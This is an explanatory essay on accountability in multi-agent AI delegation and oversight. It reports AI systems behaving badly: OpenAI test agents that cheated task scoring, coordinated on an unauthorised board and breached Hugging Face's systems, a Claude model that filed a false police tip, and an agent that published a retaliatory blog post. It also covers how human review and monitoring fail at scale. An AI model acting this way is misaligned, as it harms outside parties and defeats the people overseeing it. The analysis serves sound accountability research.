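The clearest recent example of a feedback loop among advanced agents occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the test environment cut off from the internet and the agents apart from each other. The agents nevertheless got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached internal datasets and credentials.

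About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. These figures come from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research. One agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others found it within hours, according to Harsh Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Each newcomer could read the earlier findings and add its own, so later arrivals had more to work with.

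OpenAI had not intended any of this, and the agents did not initially target Hugging Face. Many had concluded that their assigned tasks were impossible and were looking for ways to cheat the scoring. On the board, they began to divide up the work and adopt one another's goals. METR found one agent that issued roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work traceable to it, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that the messages made some agents more willing to take risks.

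This is good evidence of a loop, but it doesn't measure the loop's gain. Agents built on the same model and stuck on similar tasks would probably have made some of the same choices without exchanging any messages. The chains of delegated work are harder to explain by shared models and similar tasks alone.

Clearing the agents' message board stopped the loop only briefly. OpenAI's staff cleared it as a side effect of a security investigation they opened on 5 July, after an outage. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that the response team did not know the board existed or understand what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had a new board. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading pause was enough to stop the loop because it gave buyers time to arrive, but OpenAI's agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to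 look for help.

OpenAI had some chance to foresee the problem, since agents had been leaving one another messages since May. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company has acknowledged that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's staff did not find the agents' traces until the weekend of 18–19 July. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and gone to the FBI, as LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. The two companies first made contact around 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part the next day.

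Nobody then disputed whose agents they were. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, demanded complete records for independent researchers and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (Kumail Shah, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, 2026). In August OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with plans for tighter isolation and more monitoring. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued the company, which calls the suit "completely without merit". OpenAI has therefore publicly explained the incident, but it largely chose which records outsiders could examine, and it is still contesting the one proceeding that might impose consequences.

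### The false tip in Philadelphia

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to check their own tests. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet when it should have been isolated.

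The review covered more than 141,000 tests. If each incident appeared in one test record, someone reading 1,000 random records would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. These cases involved an ordinary communication failure between two organisations, and the published accounts contain no sign of a feedback loop.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on outside websites. In one case, its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

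Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Nobody at the company intended to mislead the police. But a program that performs tasks on random pages will eventually come across a form that matters to someone, so a ban on submitting forms was an obvious precaution.

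The police system marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. This limited the harm, but also meant nobody in Philadelphia noticed anything wrong. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October. Hugging Face had discovered its own break-in within days because it had systems to defend. An error that does no visible damage may go unnoticed for much longer, even if the same behaviour could cause serious harm elsewhere.

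The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Citing transparency and accountability, they made the incident public before Anthropic's report appeared (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). Anthropic stopped the automated process behind the tip and notified every agency involved in the reported cases. It also said it was changing its training (Mae Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). In another of the reported cases, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

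The tip shows that accountability can be weak even without a feedback loop. A single model made a single submission, and its output did not return to it. Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer, so it was clear who should answer for the tip once someone found it. But nobody found it for more than two months, and the police could not demand an explanation because they didn't know about it.

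### An attack by an agent with an anonymous owner

Finding the responsible person was harder for Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project required a human to take part in such contributions. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

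The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator said that the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software and that it had written the post without being told to. Shambaugh could not verify this. An operator who lets an agent publish under its own name with little supervision can foresee that it may publish something harmful, even without knowing whom it will attack. The agent posted an apology, but this had no consequences for the operator, who never had to answer for the post under a real name.

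Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and hold it against him. The accusation would then have passed from one automated system to another, but there is no evidence that this has happened. On a smaller scale, the dispute did lead to a second false account produced by software, when the technology site Ars Technica covered it in an article that attributed to Shambaugh quotations that an AI tool had made up. Unlike the software that wrote the post, Ars Technica had a named editor and a reputation to lose, and the editor retracted the article and apologised publicly.

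## Why does the link between a deployer's intent and the outcome weaken?

If the anonymous operator told Scott Shambaugh the truth, it took only one agent to produce an outcome its deployer did not want. Many systems put several agents between the deployer and the outcome. In a delegation chain, a person instructs an agent, which instructs another agent, and so on. The result can differ from what the person wanted because the original instructions were incomplete or because an agent left out part of them when passing them on. The agents may also bring in other agents and tools that the person never chose. With enough contributors, the outcome may not depend on any one person's wishes.

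### Filling the gaps

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a good hotel near a conference, and the agent asks a second agent for four-star hotels within 500 metres. The second agent has two requirements that the manager never stated. It cannot know that she might prefer a better hotel a kilometre away.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave four language models lists of questions to answer from the web, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent did all the searching. In another, an orchestrator (an agent that divides up a task) could not search and had to pass the questions to other agents. One orchestrator assumed that *The Calamity Club*, a book on its list, was a film, and told the next agent to look for the most notable film with that title.

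Average accuracy was 77% with or without delegation when the facts were older than the models' training data. For newer facts, the single agent got 75% right and the delegating team 66%. A likely reason is that an orchestrator usually guesses correctly on subjects it knows, whereas many of the details it added about newer subjects were wrong. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth rates, for example, fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate.

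A vague instruction can also suit the person who gives it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some participants reported ten rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. Among those who delegated, the share who behaved honestly depended on how they instructed the machine.

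| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following the participant's exact rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on example data that the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal that the participant set on a dial | about 15% |

The dial ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" in seven steps, and only people who chose the accuracy end counted as honest. Someone who set it one step away counted as a partial cheat, so the 15% may look worse than it is. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories.

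Many of these participants probably got the outcome they wanted. The dial weakened the evidence of their intent, because a setting close to "maximize profit" doesn't prove that someone wanted false reports. People also use human agents in this way. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Hamman and colleagues found that people who let someone else divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give the least away. That paper's own experiment found the opposite tendency in a different game, so delegation doesn't always make people behave worse.

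When participants wrote their instructions in plain language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and in the die game they were no more likely to ask it of machines than of people. Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out roughly 25–40% of the requests for outright cheating, even though they earned more by complying, while language models carried out 60–95%, depending on the task. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction, which removes the instruction's vagueness.

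### How much survives each handover

Even a complete instruction can lose something when one agent rewords it for the next. Information theory sets a limit on what later agents can recover. Let X be the deployer's intent, Y the message that the first agent passes on, and Z what the second agent makes of it. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality, which means that processing a message can't add information about the original that the message doesn't contain. For example, suppose the deployer wants one of two equally likely options, which is one bit of information. If each handover swaps the options 5% of the time, the first message carries about 0.71 bits about the deployer's wish, and the second about 0.55.

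The inequality allows for handovers that lose no information, such as when an agent forwards an instruction word for word. It also stops applying if a later agent can read the original instruction or ask the deployer. Both points limit the conclusions the inequality can support, including in an impossibility theorem about accountability that relies on information loss.

Small losses of intent could add up over many handovers. If each handover preserves the intent 95% of the time, the probability that it is still intact is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten handovers and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, after twenty. If a check after each handover corrects four in five errors, the error rate per handover falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability after twenty handovers rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

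These figures assume that errors at different handovers are independent. If 5% of instructions are confusing and agents handle the rest perfectly, 95% are carried out correctly however long the chain is. The figures also assume that the check catches four errors in five. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same errors and catch far fewer.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured losses over a real sequence of twenty edits. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code. Each edit was paired with another that should undo it, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would always restore the original. Every edit ran in a fresh session.

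The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. That is a lot, but less than their early losses would suggest. The third column of the table shows how much content would have remained if every pair of edits had done as much damage as the first pair.

| Model | Content left after 2 edits | After 20, at a constant rate of loss | After 20, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
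| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |

A likely reason is that the damage was uneven. Over twenty edits to Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing, while documents in other fields deteriorated badly. Once the fragile documents have lost much of their content, the average falls more slowly. A single survival rate per handover is therefore a poor predictor of how much content a particular task will lose.

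Much longer chains can lose nearly all of the original content. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate short English texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock and exploding. When each round passed through four other languages, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds.

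In the same experiments, the model preserved more of the facts when a stricter prompt told it not to add, omit or change any detail. It also preserved more at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. With almost no randomness, accuracy on translations through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

The distortions are also partly systematic. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), texts passed from model to model drifted towards particular levels of properties such as toxicity or positivity, called "attractors". The effect was stronger for toxicity than for length. When every agent in a chain shifts a message in the same direction, as happened with bias in Li and colleagues' chains, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling out.

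### When a requirement becomes a remark

Losing one detail can ruin a task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, describes an orchestrator that asked a coding agent for a tool to review contracts but left out the name of the data field that would hold the contract. The coding agent guessed three wrong names, so the finished tool never received a contract.

An agent can also pass on a requirement but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that must not send a summary to an outside vendor before a security review. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handover note includes this finding but describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

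Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with made-up business tasks. In every one, the reviewing agent correctly identified the obstacle. When the researchers passed on its finding unchanged, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. Notes that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened the requirement in 77% of episodes, and a forbidden action followed in 61%. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement more often, in 97% of episodes, but led to a forbidden action in only 32%.

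The researchers set up each kind of handover deliberately, so these rates measure the effect of such notes, not how often agents write them. The acting agents also had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding, which made mistakes more likely. Still, a further test suggests that an explicit instruction to stop matters most. With damaged notes, agents chose a forbidden action 81% of the time. Adding a label with that instruction reduced this to zero, whereas adding only the missing condition reduced it to 73%. The agents could know that an approval was missing and still not treat it as a reason to wait.

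### A team that nobody approved

In the examples so far, the deployer at least decided which agents took part. Increasingly, agents can make that decision themselves while they work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes online markets where an agent advertises a task, other agents bid for it, and the winner may pass on parts of the work. An agent's task could even be to find and assign other agents.

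A deployer may have approved every tool an agent can use without having approved the combination it ends up using. With 50 tools, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. One tool might read customer records and another might post to a public forum. Each is harmless in its intended use, but together they can publish private data. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that auditing components one at a time can't detect such harms. They also point out that testing combinations benefits everyone in an open marketplace, but whoever does the testing pays for it. Without a legal requirement, each company has a reason to leave the testing to others.

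Company boundaries make it harder for the deployer to find out what happened. Tomašev and colleagues note that if A hires B and B hires C, B may not want A to know who C is. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that the evidence needed for accountability fragments when agents delegate across such boundaries, though he has not tested this in practice.

A deployer who lets an agent choose its partners is making a decision, much like letting a manager hire staff. The deployer intends, or at least accepts, the rule for choosing, but doesn't intend each choice. The deployer is accountable for that decision, but their intent is less closely connected to the outcome than if they had picked the team. OpenAI's agents didn't even have such a rule when they divided up work on their message board.

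### When no contribution is decisive

A deployer's intent can also lose its influence when there is no chain of agents between the deployer and the outcome. If a thousand companies' agents jointly produce an outcome, any one company could often have done the opposite without changing it. No company then counts as a cause under the usual test, which is whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

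To deal with such cases, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility,

1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this one contribution. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of zero. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five of the other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one voter could decide the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is one sixth. If the vote really was 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed it alone. Then k is 0, and each has a degree of one.

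The degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one. Because the totals aren't one, the degrees can't serve directly as shares of a compensation bill. But they roughly match how people assign responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016).

The measure also works for feedback loops. In the earlier example of streaming services that inflate a song's audience, the chart grows without limit if at least five services take part. With exactly five, any one of them could stop the growth by withdrawing, so each has a degree of one. With twenty, fifteen others would have to withdraw before one service's withdrawal could stop the growth, so each service's degree falls to 1/16. Every owner could then truthfully say that withdrawing alone would not have stopped the growth.

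Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of one and the others have zero, but all ten have a degree of blame of one tenth. A deployer that can't tell whether its agent will be the decisive one is in much the same position.

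By design, these definitions ignore intentions and the alternatives people had. The results also depend on which changes the investigator treats as possible. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers two voters who both support the winner, one with 1,000 votes and the other with a single vote. If the first voter could have split the votes 500–500, the second might have been decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is one half. If the votes can't be split, it is zero.

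### An unpredictable route to the intended result

A deployer can get the intended result from a long chain without predicting its steps. A thermostat keeps a room at the set temperature even though no one predicted when a window would open. An agent repairing a program may try dozens of changes that its deployer would not have predicted, and stop when the program passes its tests. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because each comparison with the original goal restores information that the chain had lost.

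The chain in the earlier example preserves the intent through twenty handovers only 36% of the time. If a final test recognises every failure and the agents start again after each one, the chance of success rises to 89% within five attempts and almost 99% within ten, assuming the attempts are independent. A test that wrongly accepts one failure in five helps less, because only about 74% of the results it accepts are right, however many times the agents try.

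In experiments, Sun and colleagues gave agents the same damaged notes with an extra instruction to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to under 2%, although 95% of the notes still failed to convey the requirement properly. The check enforced the deployer's restriction even though the chain had lost it, but another agent that used the notes without the check could still violate the restriction.

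The Amazon booksellers had the opposite problem. Anyone who knew their two pricing rules could have predicted every price to the cent, but nobody was controlling the prices. Being able to predict each step is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling the result. This weakens the argument that a deployer can't be held responsible for an outcome because the agents' behaviour was unpredictable. It matters more whether the deployer could have noticed and corrected a deviation in time.

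Correcting deviations requires a fixed target, like a thermostat's set temperature, and a way to measure the result against it. The measure can fall short of the deployer's intent, as it did when OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat the scoring of their tasks. Some deviations also go unnoticed until it is too late to correct them. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the errors were few but severe, and nothing alerted the user to them.

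Feedback is also useless if the recipient ignores it. One of Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators received the correct publication year for a novel, 2016, but rejected it because it conflicted with the orchestrator's own date of 2022. In other cases, an agent didn't report that it had failed to open a web page, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing the agents to report such failures helped only to a limited extent.

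### Building checks into the chain

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose building checks into delegation. An agent would delegate a task only if someone could verify the result. Otherwise it would divide the task further until each part had a suitable check, such as an automated test for a piece of code. An agent with an ambiguous instruction would question it or ask a person, even if no safety rule forbade carrying it out. Agents would also pass on only the permissions each part requires, so a mistake far down the chain could do less damage.

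One proposal for longer chains is to use signed reports. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and signs a report on it. A checks B's own work and whether B verified C's properly. B is responsible to A for the whole task and can't avoid that responsibility by blaming C. A doesn't have to inspect every agent, but an error that B overlooks will reach A with B's signed approval.

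*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes a similar treatment for safety constraints. Each agent would inherit them as signed records and check them before any critical action. If it worked, this would prevent the weakening that Sun and colleagues measured, because requirements could no longer be reduced to passing comments when agents summarize them.

Tomašev and colleagues also want "liability firebreaks" in long chains, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority. Accepting liability would mean little unless a company or an insurer backed the agent. Stopping could help a great deal. If a person reviewed the work after the fifth, tenth and fifteenth handovers and corrected every error, only errors from the last five handovers could remain. The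 twenty-step chain would then preserve the intent 77% of the time instead of 36%.

Tomašev and colleagues present no experiments to support their proposal, and they acknowledge several drawbacks. Verification takes time and money, so agents that compete on price have a reason to skip it unless rules require it. Reassigning work after every failure could send a task back and forth between barely qualified agents, so they suggest waiting periods before an agent can bid again. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests may start granting them without checking them properly.

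## What changes when people no longer review each decision?

A person can oversee an agent in three broad ways. If an agent pays a company's invoices, an accountant could approve each payment before it goes out, watch the payments and stop the agent if something looks wrong, or tell the agent to pay all valid invoices on time and then review the monthly accounts themselves. An accountant who approved a payment can fairly be asked to explain it, but one who only set the goal may never have heard of the payment that went wrong, and could then explain only the instruction and the decision to use an agent.

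Many products mix these arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several intermediate forms, such as reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out, changing a proposed action, and having agents flag irreversible steps.

### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic, which sells agents, published some of the most detailed figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study covers Claude Code, its programming agent, and other companies' agents that run on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

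Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to supervising them. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions taken by other companies' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, which have more to check. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

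Claude Code users no longer normally approve each action. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from August, an automated check would replace most permission requests in new sessions on several subscription plans. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests turned off.

### Five, 30 and 300 agents

An August 2026 opinion piece in Observer argues that one person can read the output of five agents, can only sample the output of 30, and must rely almost entirely on the log for 300. As an illustration, suppose each agent makes 40 important decisions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to examine each one. In a full working day of 400 minutes, the reviewer can examine 200 decisions, which is the daily total for five agents.

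| Agents | Decisions a day | Share one reviewer can examine | Reviewers needed to examine all | Time per decision if one reviewer covers all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100% | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 1,200 | 17% | 6 | 20 seconds |
| 300 | 12,000 | 1.7% | 60 | 2 seconds |

Sampling works well for common errors. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a random daily sample of 200 will contain about ten of them. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, 300 agents make 12 errors a day, and the sample has an 18% chance of including any. On average, the reviewer sees the first error on the fifth or sixth day, after the agents have made more than 60 errors. Even a sample with no errors can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate just under 1.5%, or nearly 180 errors a day.

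When errors are correlated, the way the reviewer chooses the sample matters. If one of the 300 agents gets everything wrong, a random sample of 200 decisions has a 49% chance of including any of its decisions. Taking one decision from each of 200 different agents raises the chance to 67%. If all the agents share a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, samples may show no errors for months, until hundreds of decisions go wrong on the same day and the reviewer notices immediately, but too late to prevent the damage.

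Some errors can't be seen in any single decision. A lender might refuse applicants from one group twice as often as equally reliable applicants from another, even though each refusal could look defensible. A reviewer would have to compare the groups to notice, and reading more individual refusals would not help much.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. One option is to concentrate on the actions that could have the worst consequences. If 0.8% of the 12,000 decisions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, there would be 96 a day, and one reviewer could examine them in just over three hours. But someone has to recognise those actions in advance. The instructions behind the false police tip in Philadelphia, for example, did not rule out submitting forms.

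### Approving without checking

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who examines a bad decision will notice the problem. Reviewers often miss it, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

To test whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

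Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

If attention is as poor as in this test, reviewing every decision may catch few more errors than reviewing a sample. With 30 agents, a reviewer who examines one decision in six and catches four in five of the errors there will find about 13% of all errors. The testers caught roughly the same share when they had to approve every action. However, approval can stop an error before it does damage.

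Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, such as one that showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

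Programmers take shortcuts when they oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they treat an agent's plan as a guide to what it did, accept passing tests as proof that code is correct, and skim the rest. The paper argues that the amount of material makes these habits necessary, though some carry risks.

People seem to engage more when they review a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan lets them judge many actions at once, while they can still change the approach. When users interrupt the agent, they most often do so to correct it or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Both findings suggest that review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, but neither measures whether stepping in improved the final work.

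Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also wears down the skills it requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get at taking over. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions during a plan already under way. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits their account of fatigue, but a drop within one session doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

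### Learning a machine's bias

Adding a person to a loop helps only if that person's judgement stays independent of the machine's. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants in total (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65.3% of new groups. The bias grew from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

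Another 50 people first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials, each time answering before they saw the network's answer, so they could not simply copy it. The share of "more sad" choices in these first answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. A separate group that saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

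Part of the difference came from whether participants believed they were disagreeing with an AI or a person. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, the rate fell from 33% to 17%. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it rose from 11% to 32%.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels, changing just enough of them to add a three-point bias, the network's bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same small bias, it called every group of faces sad. Inconsistent human decisions may therefore be riskier training data than their average bias suggests.

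Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they measured only one pass through it, because they did not train a new network on the second group's answers. A second pass might add less to the effect. It is also not known how long the effect lasts.

The same mechanism can improve judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to participants' starting points, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer may therefore sincerely but wrongly report having judged independently.

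The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. The researchers asked 100 participants which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants picked a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no significant change.

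Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar risk in agents that learn from users' approvals. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary without checking it, and the developer treats the approval as evidence of good work. Training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers scrutinise these even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

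### Correcting the wrong agent

When several agents contribute to a bad outcome, the person in charge also has to work out which one to correct. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence and another how many for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw the final score.

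The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed six games each from 26 of them. Scores depended mainly on when players sent out their defenders and less on the timing of attacks. Sending defenders late and gradually worked best, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several immediately.

After a bad game, many players kept the same defence strategy but delayed their attacks. Those who had attacked early were much more likely to change their timing after a bad game than after a good one. They acted as if the attack adviser, which favoured early attacks, had been at fault, although changing their defence would have helped more. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and kept aircraft in reserve.

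This evidence about blame is indirect, because the researchers inferred blame from how people played and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players rated each adviser. Holding aircraft back after a loss could also be ordinary caution. Every game had two advisers and the same delay, so the experiment can't show whether having two advisers or the delay caused the mistake. The delay was only a few minutes, and players could see a running score, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a good decision.

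Parakh and Feigh also cite a 2025 study by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, which found that people tend to credit both the human and the AI for good outcomes but blame only one of them for a bad outcome, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. If a supervisor blames the wrong agent, the one that caused the problem carries on unchanged.

### The moral crumple zone

Outsiders can also blame the wrong party, often the person closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas blaming the operator harms a person to protect the technology's reputation.

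One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when the reactor was losing coolant. The control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

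In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who put the plane into a stall. It crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Elish accepts that the pilots could have corrected the stall. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, so they had little practice for such an emergency.

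The self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that they accused her of being distracted by her phone, which she denied using, and that US safety investigators named her failure as the main cause. Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that she later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

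Vasquez had a clear task and could brake, so she had more control than Elish's term implies. But blaming her doesn't explain why the car relied on one person's constant attention, or why its automatic emergency braking was off. She and the people who made those choices could all deserve some of the blame.

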